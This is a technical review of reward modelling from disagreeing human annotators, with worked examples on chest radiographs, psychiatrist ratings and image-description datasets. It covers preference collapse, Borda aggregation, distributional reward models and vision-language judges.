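$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $r$ the reward. For a policy that starts even between the two reports, the odds of "no nodule" become $e^{g/\beta}$. The table gives the probability that the trained policy writes "no nodule".

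| Readers who prefer "no nodule" | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **51%** | 0.04 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| **60%** | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| **70%** | 0.85 | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| **90%** | 2.20 | 90% | 98.8% | over 99.99% |

The objective does not reward the policy for reproducing the vote. At β = 0.1, raising the probability of "no nodule" from 50% to 100% increases the average reward by about 0.42 and the penalty by only 0.07, so training moves the policy nearly all the way to 100%. Someone who ran the policy ten times on this image before training would see both answers and might suspect that the case was difficult, but after training all ten reports would almost certainly say "no nodule".

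At β = 1 the policy matches the readers only because it started with equal probabilities for the two answers. A policy that began by writing "no nodule" 10% of the time would end at about 21%. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that the penalty passes on the starting policy's bias even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case, in which the minority view all but disappears, "preference collapse". Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which makes the best policy's probabilities proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. The policy would then end up writing "no nodule" 70% of the time, whatever its starting probabilities.

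Xiao and colleagues tested a version of this on two language models. It reduced a measure of the distance between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for one model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the other. The tests used text. One of the paper's examples is a request to suggest a drink, where it is sensible to offer coffee to some people and tea to others. Varying the answer is less sensible for a radiograph, because a policy that matched the vote would write "nodule" in three of every ten reports on the same image and "no nodule" in the other seven, without mentioning doubt in any of them.

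Developers can also limit how much a one-sided label counts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. If every stored vote on a pair agrees, the log-odds are infinite, and no value of β limits how far the policy moves. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a response to this kind of overfitting. IPO uses the vote share instead of the log-odds, and the share cannot exceed 1. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the IPO loss and cites a synthetic test in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. With β = 0.1 and two responses that start out equally likely, that loss raises the probability of the preferred response to 99.3% after a unanimous vote and to 88% after a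 70–30 split. If the dataset stores only majority labels, both cases end at 99.3%.

### When "possible nodule" is an available answer

With a third draft that reads "possible nodule", the policy can produce a single report that expresses doubt. Whether training favours this draft depends on how readers rank it. Suppose 70% of readers rank "no nodule" first, 30% rank "nodule" first, and all of them rank "possible nodule" second. "No nodule" still has the highest reward, and at β = 0.1 the policy produces it 99.7% of the time.

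The result changes if some readers are unsure and prefer a report that admits it.

| Share of readers | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **45%** | no nodule | possible nodule | nodule |
| **25%** | possible nodule | no nodule | nodule |
| **15%** | possible nodule | nodule | no nodule |
| **15%** | nodule | possible nodule | no nodule |

These readers still prefer "no nodule" to "nodule" by 70% to 30%, but 55% of them prefer "possible nodule" to "no nodule". If they compare all three pairs equally often, the reward for "possible nodule" is about 0.37 higher than for "no nodule". A policy that starts with all three answers equally likely and trains at β = 0.1 then writes "possible nodule" about 98% of the time. Optimisation has again made one answer nearly certain, but the patient's doctor can see from this answer that there is doubt.

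The policy also has to write the hedge often enough before training. If the hedge starts with a probability of 0.1%, the same rewards and penalty raise it only to about 8%. The reward model also has to learn to tell from the image when the hedge is appropriate. If it learns only that readers like cautious wording, it will reward "possible nodule" on clear lungs too.

Merging categories afterwards can undo the benefit. If a developer took the first choices of the readers in the table and counted "possible nodule" as "present", as Duggan and colleagues did with "hedge", 55% of the readers would count as reporting a nodule. If the readers had to choose between "nodule" and "no nodule", only 30% would report one.

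### Readers with different thresholds

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context includes the annotator's identity and therefore a radiologist's personal threshold for calling a finding. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of votes it wins against the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

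Suppose that in a borderline case of pulmonary oedema, 60% of readers have a high threshold and rank the drafts "no oedema", "possible oedema", "oedema". The other 40% have a lower threshold and rank them "possible oedema", "oedema", "no oedema".

| Votes won by | Against "no oedema" | Against "possible oedema" | Against "oedema" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No oedema** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
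| **Possible oedema** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| **Oedema** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

"No oedema" wins a head-to-head vote against each of the other drafts, but "possible oedema" has a higher average vote share because every reader prefers it to "oedema". The fitted reward for "possible oedema" is about 0.31 higher than for "no oedema". The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail to choose an option that wins every head-to-head vote, and that training from comparisons has the same flaw.

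If the developer never shows readers the plain "oedema" draft, "no oedema" wins by 0.41. Including a draft that no reader ranks first therefore changes which of the other two the policy learns to write. The drafts usually come from the policy, so a policy that often overcalls oedema could make "possible oedema" look better by comparison. "Possible oedema" may well be the best description of this image, but nobody on the project decided that it should win.

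Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the reward model still ranks the answers by their average value to annotators. Careless clicks add roughly this kind of noise, but readers' thresholds do not, because they strongly affect how readers value "oedema" on a borderline image and hardly matter on a clear one.

Votes also don't record how much is at stake. In one of the paper's examples, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers, most of whom are well off and don't want to read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, even though it matters greatly to the minority and only slightly annoys the majority. Likewise, a reader may vote for "nodule" because missing a cancer would be far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, but the vote still counts only once. The paper also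 proves that no method can always recover the answers' average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. A developer who wants missed cancers to be penalized more heavily has to build that into the reward separately.

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport. If the high-threshold readers all ranked "possible oedema" last, its average would fall to 40% and "no oedema" would win. Paid readers probably have little reason to vote tactically, but users who rate a chatbot's answers might have more.

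### Why people disagree about chatbot answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied real split votes in two datasets of text answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the team inferred preferences from the scores. The team counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

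The team examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
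| **Style** | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| **Refusals** | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| **Errors** | Mistakes and invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference, so training should not treat it as noise. Their breakdown of causes is of little use for studying readers who mark nodules, since those readers aren't choosing between lengths or formats. It is more relevant when radiologists compare whole reports. The category closest to disagreement about what an image shows is "errors", where annotators may overlook a mistake or differ on how much it matters. When some annotators miss a nodule, treating both sides as equally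 legitimate would reward the policy for missing it too.

The team then trained reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter language model and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels predicted on average that 79% of people would choose the answer it scored higher. It still predicted 66% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Training on every vote lowered these figures to 67% and 58%.

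Keeping every vote made the models less confident overall but didn't help them identify the contested pairs. The team used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well a small reward gap identified pairs with strongly opposed votes. Models with a single score per answer got 0.40 to 0.49, including those trained on all votes and two much larger public reward models. The log-odds result describes a pair with unlimited votes. On a new pair, the reward model has to predict disagreement from the text, and it evidently did not learn to do so from a few thousand examples. A language model used as a judge was no better, since it named a winner in 74% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 73% of those with high agreement.

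In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness with a different test. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A public reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for questions with one correct answer, but at only 0.57 where several answers could be correct. The team then asked a language model to vote ten times on each training pair, and required a larger reward gap where those votes agreed. This raised the correlation to 0.63 for questions with several possible answers and left it unchanged for those with one.

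Generating artificial votes with a model is cheaper than paying annotators, but it is riskier for images than for text. A model can often predict that people will disagree about a joke or a long answer. To predict that radiologists will disagree about a faint shadow, it has to detect the shadow. If it doesn't, all the artificial votes will be for "no nodule", and training on them will make the reward model more confident in the same mistake.

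### Reward models that output a distribution

If a reward model gives each answer a single score, two answers get almost the same score whether everyone finds them equally good or some people strongly prefer one and others strongly prefer the other. Several teams have therefore trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer $a$ a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, which represents variation between annotators or other hidden context. The probability that an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ is

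$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 70–30 vote fixes only the ratio inside the brackets, at about 0.52. The means could be 0.52 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 5.2 apart with a spread of 10, so the model needs comparisons with other answers to separate the two.

They tested this on a public set of chatbot comparisons. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer for half of the pairs and the less harmful one for the other half. The reward model was not told which criterion they had used. Differences between answers accounted for 0.89 of the variation in predicted scores when the model trained on helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop made it possible to detect the hidden context without a record of which criterion annotators had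 used.

Using the spread of predicted scores can also make a reward model less likely to favor harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A distributional model that scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range did so 13% of the time. It judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the standard model.

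Zhang and colleagues used the strength of each preference to separate the difference between two answers' mean scores from the disagreement among annotators. In their model, a difference in score of less than 0.5 is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference and anything larger is a significant one. If two answers have equal means and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 68% of annotators should call a tie and almost none should have a significant preference. With a standard deviation of 3, only about 13% should call a tie and 62% should have a significant preference, split evenly between the two answers. The model trains on these vote shares. It predicted preferences as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models, and its AUC for finding contested pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A version that predicted the distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2,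 which is better than chance, but it would still misclassify many pairs.

A normal distribution has one peak, so it poorly represents a panel split between high and low scores. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model that doesn't fix the distribution's shape in advance. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a language model's encoding of the question and answer, until a score remains. Each run can give a different score, and 32 runs form a distribution that may have several peaks.

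The diffusion model's predictions were compared with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, the model also had a smaller distance than the baseline (0.85 against 1.02) but did slightly worse on two other measures. This mixed result matters for images because correctness is closer to perception than helpfulness is.

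The model produced separate peaks for 63% of answers that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of answers whose human ratings were at most one point apart. A developer who sent every answer with several peaks to a second panel would therefore send many that people already agreed about.

Training the method on comparisons is a bigger limitation for contested labels. A comparison provides no scores, so Wang and colleagues invent them, setting the chosen answer's score a fixed distance above the rejected one's. If the developer stores only the majority's choice, a three-to-two split and a unanimous vote produce the same invented scores. The model can still learn some spread in scores if similar answers win in some comparisons and lose in others, but it can't recover how the annotators split on each comparison.

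Skipping uncertain decisions brought the clearest benefit. The model's accuracy rose from 81% to 88% when it skipped the 30% of helpfulness comparisons with the most uncertain predictions. For choices that could not be skipped, the team subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean score, which improved accuracy by less than 0.4 points in every test. Language models trained with the diffusion reward scored slightly higher on one benchmark (74.8) than those trained with two ordinary reward models (73.6 and 71.5). However, the method normally averages its samples into one reward, so this gain does not show that the language models learned from the spread of the samples.

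For the nodule, subtracting part of the spread in readers' scores from each answer's mean could change which answer wins. Suppose readers give a report 4 points if it matches their opinion and 0 if it contradicts it. "No nodule" then has a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1.83. If half of the readers give "possible nodule" 2 points and half give it 3, its mean is 2.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5. "No nodule" has the higher mean, but after subtracting 0.4 standard deviations, "possible nodule" wins by 2.30 to 2.07. This method works only where readers disagree, so it doesn't help with a nodule that they all miss.

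### Psychiatrists with different standards

All these methods assume that annotators' scores measure the same thing. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) examined a case where they did not. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages on eight factors, from 1 to 5. They had detailed descriptions of each score and had practised together for 90 minutes. The team measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" (how clearly a response states the chatbot's limits) to 0.295 for active listening.

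One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 92% of the responses a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist, Rater A, gave a 4. In interviews, Rater C explained that a high score required the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both applied their own standard consistently, and an average of 3 would reflect neither standard.

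The figure is low partly because Rater C's scores varied too little to track differences between responses. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one rater scoring high when the others scored low. A constant difference in strictness between raters can also make alpha negative, because alpha counts it as disagreement on every response.

If psychiatrists compare pairs of responses instead of scoring them, constant differences in strictness disappear, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still choose the same response, but differences in their criteria remain. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.90), while Rater C's were almost unrelated (0.05), so the two would probably choose differently when one response was warmer and the other stated its limits more clearly. A reward model trained on their choices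 would combine their criteria by Borda count.

Disagreement was greatest on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and smallest on those about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would help, because it would require a psychiatrist to give up a defensible clinical approach. They suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start rating and storing it with their ratings. The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States. Each rated every response once, so the study could not measure how consistent each rater was.

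The result concerns judgements of text, and as Rater B pointed out, no objective test can show whether a response is good. CT can confirm whether a nodule is present, so these reliability figures don't carry over to radiographs. However, annotators of radiographs can also apply different standards to threshold labels such as "mild oedema". Part of the dispute about boundaries could also be reduced to factual questions. Annotators could record separately whether the assistant says it is an AI and whether it recommends professional help, and would probably agree on both. The developer would still have to decide which of these the policy should be rewarded for.

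## Feedback on image descriptions

In the text datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, annotators disagreed about style more often than about mistakes. They have more to dispute with vision-language models, which reply in writing to an image and a question, because one answer about a photograph can contain a dozen claims about what it shows. Annotators can judge the whole answer or mark the words that the photograph does not support. Two datasets with three annotators per answer each used a different one of these methods, and their instructions give opposite rules for handling the same doubtful claim.

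### Judging the whole answer

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench* at Meta to test reward models. It contains 5,211 pairs of answers. For short answers and code, they took the correct answer from existing datasets. For the general categories, they had two models from a set of six respond to each request, such as describing a photograph in detail. Three annotators then decided whether each answer was correct and which of the two was better, with ties allowed.

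In pilot rounds, some annotators flagged details that could not be determined from the image, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Annotators then received new instructions to report only major errors and omissions, and to focus on what was objectively wrong. The share of correctness judgements that were unanimous rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

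When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees. A unanimity rate of 0.61 therefore means that two annotators agreed 74% of the time, and a rate of 0.75 means 83%. This increase does not prove that they saw the images more alike. Suppose they called half the answers wrong under the old instructions and a fifth under the new ones, because small errors no longer counted. The agreement expected by chance would rise from 50% to 68%, and kappa would be 0.48 both times. Those shares are hypothetical, but the unanimity rates alone do not rule out something similar.

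Yasunaga and colleagues then filtered the comparisons, as the possible votes on answers A and B show.

| Three votes | Label in the dataset |
|---|---|
| **A, A, A** | A is better |
| **A, A, tie** | A is better |
| **A, A, B** | A is better |
| **A, tie, tie** | none (pair dropped) |
| **A, B, tie** | none (pair dropped) |

For college-level and mathematical questions, they also discarded about 40% of the remaining examples because experts found flawed reasoning behind correct final answers.

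### What the filter removes

Dropping undecided pairs makes sense in a test, since a reward model's choices on them are weak evidence of its quality. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, were stricter and kept a question about an image only if three annotators independently answered it correctly. In their pilot, many apparent failures of perception came from vague questions, such as ones that didn't specify whether to count an object cut off by the edge of the picture. They rewrote these questions until annotators read them the same way.

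Rewriting a question works when its wording is unclear, but it cannot show whether the liquid in the garage is oil. A developer who wants unanimous labels therefore has to drop or replace that question. The resulting test measures whether a model gives the answers that all annotators agree on, and it contains no images for which the best answer is that nobody can tell.

Meta's instructions, by contrast, leave the garage photograph in the data. Neither an answer that mentions "a pool of oil" nor one that mentions a dark liquid, perhaps water or oil, contains a major error under these instructions. The annotators then choose the better answer by criteria that include accuracy, depth and level of detail, and some may well prefer the confident guess because it is more specific. If a developer collected training data with the same instructions, the reward model could learn to favour guesses that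 annotators cannot refute.

The filter also keeps some disagreement, since a two-to-one split gets the same label as a unanimous vote. Annotators could answer "I don't know" when asked about errors, but the final correctness labels are only yes or no.

One category does reward doubt. Each item pairs a photograph of a person with a question such as whether the person is rich or poor, and the correct answer is "unclear". Models from late 2024 scored between 20% and 94.5% in this category, and the best reached 72% on the whole benchmark. Those models are now outdated, but the category still has a weakness because its correct answer never changes. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, used the same method to train two simple reward models, one on a smaller vision-language model and one on a larger one. One scored 99.8% in this category and the other 19%.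 They attribute the gap to opposite preferences about answer length, so a high score here can come from a length preference.

### Marking the unsupported words

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, asked annotators to mark the exact words that an image does not support. Their dataset, SHEEP, has 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five vision-language models wrote 18,400 of them, and people wrote the other 1,600 with deliberate mistakes. Many of the images show odd things, such as a three-legged cat, or come with questions that assume something false. Annotators also labelled each marked passage as an invention, a wrong description, misread text, a wrong count or another type of error.

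In one example, a French question asks what the black sheep is doing. The model replies that the sheep is grazing, and that its visibly bent head indicates it is busy grazing in the surrounding lawn. All three annotators labelled their marks "invention", the label for things that are not in the image at all, so they evidently saw no black sheep doing this, but they marked different amounts of text.

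| Part of the answer, in translation | Annotators who marked it |
|---|---|
| **"black sheep", "grazing on the grass", "head bent down", "it is busy grazing"** | 3 of 3 |
| **"is in the process of", "one can see its", "which indicates that"** | 2 of 3 |
| **"The", "in the surrounding green lawn"** | 1 of 3 |

The dataset stores these shares for every character, along with each annotator's own marks. The shares show which claims the annotators rejected, whereas a single label for the whole answer would record only that they all found an error. The shares therefore preserve some of the reasoning that is lost when annotators only choose between two answers.

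But a share of one third does not have to mean doubt about the image. All three annotators in this example agreed that the answer was wrong and why, but one marked the entire answer even though the instructions asked for the fewest characters that would need to change. The average overlap between pairs of annotators, measured as the text both marked divided by the text either marked, is only 0.59. Elsewhere, a share of one third may come from the only annotator who noticed a real mistake. Someone has to look at the individual marks to distinguish the two cases.

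The guidelines define an error as anything inaccurate or more specific than the image allows. If a caption says an ordinary tropical beach is in Thailand, "Thailand" is an error, even if the photographer was there. By the same rule, annotators should mark "oil" on the garage floor as an error if the photograph doesn't show what the liquid is, whereas Meta's annotators should accept it. Careful annotators following different sets of instructions could therefore label the same sentence differently.

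Mickus and colleagues regard expressions of uncertainty as desirable, so they told annotators not to mark phrases such as "it looks like" or "possibly". Annotators still had to check the claim that followed, so in "possibly oil" they could mark "oil" as an error. A reward based on these marks would therefore do little to train a model to add "possibly" to a guess. It would favour "a dark liquid", which describes only what the photograph shows. That is a sensible rule for captions, though a reader deciding whether the floor is slippery might find "possibly oil" more useful.

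### Agreement and how the answers were chosen

Agreement in SHEEP depended on how the team chose the answers. The team picked some model answers at random and used Gemma 3, one of the five models that wrote them, to preselect others that probably contained errors.

| Source of the answers | Agreement on whether there is an error | Agreement on the type of error |
|---|---|---|
| **Model answers, random** | 0.41 | 0.43 |
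| **Model answers, preselected** | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| **Written by people** | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The middle column uses a version of Krippendorff's alpha that assumes two annotators would agree half the time by chance. A value of 0.41 means that two annotators agreed on about 70% of answers, and 0.57 means about 78%. At those rates, all three annotators would have agreed on roughly 56% of the random answers and 68% of the human-written ones, compared with 75% under Meta's final instructions. The annotators, images and questions also differed, so the instructions explain at most part of this gap. The last column covers only answers in which all three annotators had found an error.

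Mickus and colleagues see the higher agreement as a reason to test error detectors on human-written answers. The agreement also results from how people wrote those answers. Each writer had to insert one type of mistake and make sure a reader could find it from the image alone. The writers therefore did in advance what Meta's filter did afterwards, and made few claims that the image leaves unclear.

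*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams built detectors for the errors in SHEEP. Each detector had to estimate the probability that each character was part of an unsupported claim. One of the three main scores was the Spearman correlation between a character's probability and the share of annotators who marked it, which measures how closely the two rank the characters in the same order. In the sheep answer, a good detector should give "black sheep" a higher probability than "lawn". The correlation ignores the size of the numbers, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 score the same as 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. A detector could therefore match the order perfectly while its probabilities were far too high or too low, which would matter if a developer used them as a reward.

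Another measure was the overlap between the characters that the detector marked and those that at least one annotator marked. This also ignores what share of the annotators marked each character. One annotator marked all 168 characters of the sheep answer, so a detector that marked only the 74 characters that every annotator marked would score 0.44, while one that marked everything would score 1.

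The best systems averaged 0.58 on the correlation, 0.46 on a version that also required the right type of error, and 0.51 on overlap. The ranking of the teams was uncertain. When the organisers resampled the test answers, the English system that led on the second measure could plausibly have finished anywhere from first to tenth. Annotators marked nothing in 15.5% to 25.5% of the test answers, depending on the language, but the systems marked nothing in 30.7% to 46.0%. The systems must therefore have left some flawed answers unmarked, and a policy trained on rewards from such a detector would keep those errors.

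### Judges that see the error and miss it anyway

Annotation at this level of detail is slow, so developers often use a vision-language model to judge answers instead. Such a judge can fail because it misreads the image. It can also describe the image correctly when asked about it directly, but then accept an answer that contradicts that description. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separates the two failures.

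The researchers began with a correct answer and had a model change one visual fact in it, such as a colour, a number or a position, while keeping the reasoning fluent. An edited answer might say there are four chairs instead of three and then reason sensibly from four. The judge made an error if it scored the edited answer at least as high as the original. The researchers then asked the judge the visual question by itself. A wrong reply meant the judge had misread the image, and a correct one meant it had relied on the answer's text over its own reading.

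| Judge | Misread the image | Read it correctly but trusted the text | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B** | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| **Flex-Judge-VL-7B** | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| **Flex-Judge-VL-7B after further training** | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

Misplaced trust was the more common failure for both untrained judges. Some of these cases may be misreadings, because a judge can answer a direct question correctly by guessing. But a second comparison supports the same finding. The judges picked the original more than 80% of the time when the edit damaged both the visual fact and the reasoning, but their accuracy was more than ten points lower when only the visual fact was wrong. They were relying on bad reasoning to recognise a bad answer, much as the judges of computer-use recordings relied on the agent's own account.

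The remedy was to train the judge on answers whose only flaw is visual. Each of about 3,000 examples had a correct answer, a copy with a wrong visual fact, and a copy with a wrong fact and faulty reasoning. The judge had to rank them in that order, earning a reward of 1 for the right order, less for orders further from it, and 0 for the reverse. Its trust in false text fell by nearly half and its misreadings by less than a third, so the training seems to have improved its use of visual evidence more than its ability to see. However, the test used the same kind of edits as the training, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with them.

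The improvement was more modest when measured against human scores, which the test's benchmark also contains. The correlation between Flex-Judge's scores and the human ones rose from 0.404 to 0.466. Park and colleagues also trained versions of the judge on 10,000 examples each to find the source of the improvement. Ordinary preference pairs raised the correlation to 0.454, pairs with edited visual facts to 0.458, and ranking all three answers to 0.476. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on preferences of any kind.

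The method also requires knowing which visual claim is true. If someone changed "oil" to "water" in a description of the garage floor, the two descriptions would have no correct ranking, but the judge would still be rewarded for preferring the original. Training on contested images in this way would teach the judge to favor the first writer's guess.

### Visual errors in current models

Park's judges were small models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. The best models of late 2026 are much better at interpreting images, but they still make mistakes that people easily avoid. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, some with images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average dropped to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question.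 Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less there than on text.

Su and colleagues found larger gaps. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 65.6% of their questions in at least one of three tries, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. They had removed questions that models already answered well, so the scores don't measure how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph. Kelly and colleagues also built their test from questions that some model had failed.

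A judge's random errors, like annotators' slips of attention, tend to cancel out in training, but recurring errors do not. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at questions that call for visual intuition, and attributed 53% of the failures to perception. Where five or more models failed the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. In a panel of models, a clear majority would often make the same mistake.

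Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), a post by the company behind the benchmark, includes examples in which GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts. They answered that the chains on a horse-drawn plough were slack when they were taut, and that a library shelf had no room for two more books. A less clear example asks from which side of a painting a traveller entered. The models answered "the lower-left side", but the stored answer is the bottom edge. This disagreement could be partly about where a side begins, but a reward for matching the stored answer would score the models' answer the same as their mistake about the chains.

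Models are sometimes better annotators than people. *FlowBench* (2026) asks spatial questions about scenes after an imagined change. GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category on the real scenes, although people were more accurate than all the untrained models on simulated scenes. People did worst on questions with a distance threshold, such as how many objects count as near another. They got 71.3% of these right, compared with 85.6% for GPT-6 Astra. On questions about relations such as left and right, people scored 87.2% and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions, but it suggests that a developer could reasonably let a model measure distances and ask people to check what is in the picture.

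### What happens after training

A judge that agrees with annotators is useful for training only if it leads a policy to make fewer false claims. Li and colleagues tested this link and found it weak. They trained small reward models to prefer a caption from the web over a copy with one changed detail, such as a blue fence in place of a red one. These pairs needed no human judgements of which caption was better, and the two captions had the same author and style and nearly the same length. They trained another reward model to prefer people's captions to a model's captions of the same images. This one apparently learned to recognise the writer. It did worse than chance on Multimodal RewardBench and tended to choose captions with more invented objects.

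Two reward models trained on different parts of the edited captions had almost the same accuracy on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, 59.7% and 60.3%. But they scored 72.0% and 78.4% on another benchmark's questions about false visual claims. A developer who compared only the first pair of scores would have missed this difference.

Li and colleagues then had a policy write 16 captions for each image and a reward model choose one. They measured the share of chosen captions that mentioned an object not on the photograph's reference list. Captions chosen by reward models trained on edited captions did no better than the policy's single default caption. A reward model trained on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own answers, sorted into right and wrong by an automatic check, lowered the share by 5.1 percentage points, but it scored lower than the earlier reward models on every reward benchmark.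 The policy's real mistakes evidently differed from edits such as a changed colour or number.

The same check supplied the training labels and measured the result, so the gain looks more general than it is. The check covers only objects on a fixed list and would miss a wrong colour, a wrong count or a claim that the liquid on the floor is oil.

These results come from choosing among captions without changing the policy. Li and colleagues also trained the policy with DPO on pairs of its own outputs. Before training, 44.6% of its captions mentioned an absent object. The share fell to 39.0% when a reward model picked the better caption in each pair, to 41.4% when the automatic check did, and to 41.2% when the choice was random. Random choice gives no information about which caption is right, yet it produced more than half of the largest improvement. Without the random pairs for comparison, all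 of that improvement would have looked like an effect of the feedback.

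## Radiology report models rewarded for matching one report

Hospitals have a written report for almost every radiograph they take, so a developer can train a model to write reports without asking anyone to judge its drafts. A reference-based reward scores each draft by how closely it matches the report on file. That report usually records one reading on one day, by a radiologist who knew the patient's history and was writing for a particular doctor.

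Much of this work uses MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 377,000 chest radiographs from one American hospital. According to *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), the radiologists there use a template with standard headings but can override it, so the structure of the reports varies between radiologists.

### How a draft earns its reward

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, use a typical reward. The model writes several drafts for one radiograph. A program called CheXbert then reads each draft and the report on file, and marks 14 labels, such as oedema or fracture, as positive or negative in each text. The reward for draft $o$, given the report on file $y$, is

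$$r = F1\big(C(o), C(y)\big) + \gamma\,\text{BLEU}(o, y)$$

where $C$ stands for CheXbert's labels and BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two texts share. Lu and colleagues first train with $\gamma = 0$, so that only the labels count, and later add a small bonus for similar wording. The program never looks at the image.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each draft's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Drafts with a positive result become more likely and the others less likely.

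*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case in which such a reward would go wrong. The radiologist wrote that mild oedema could not be excluded and did not mention a pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). Most of the five radiologists who later labelled the image marked an effusion, and a radiologist who reviewed the case concluded that the report was wrong. Suppose the effusion is small and the program counts "cannot exclude oedema" as oedema.

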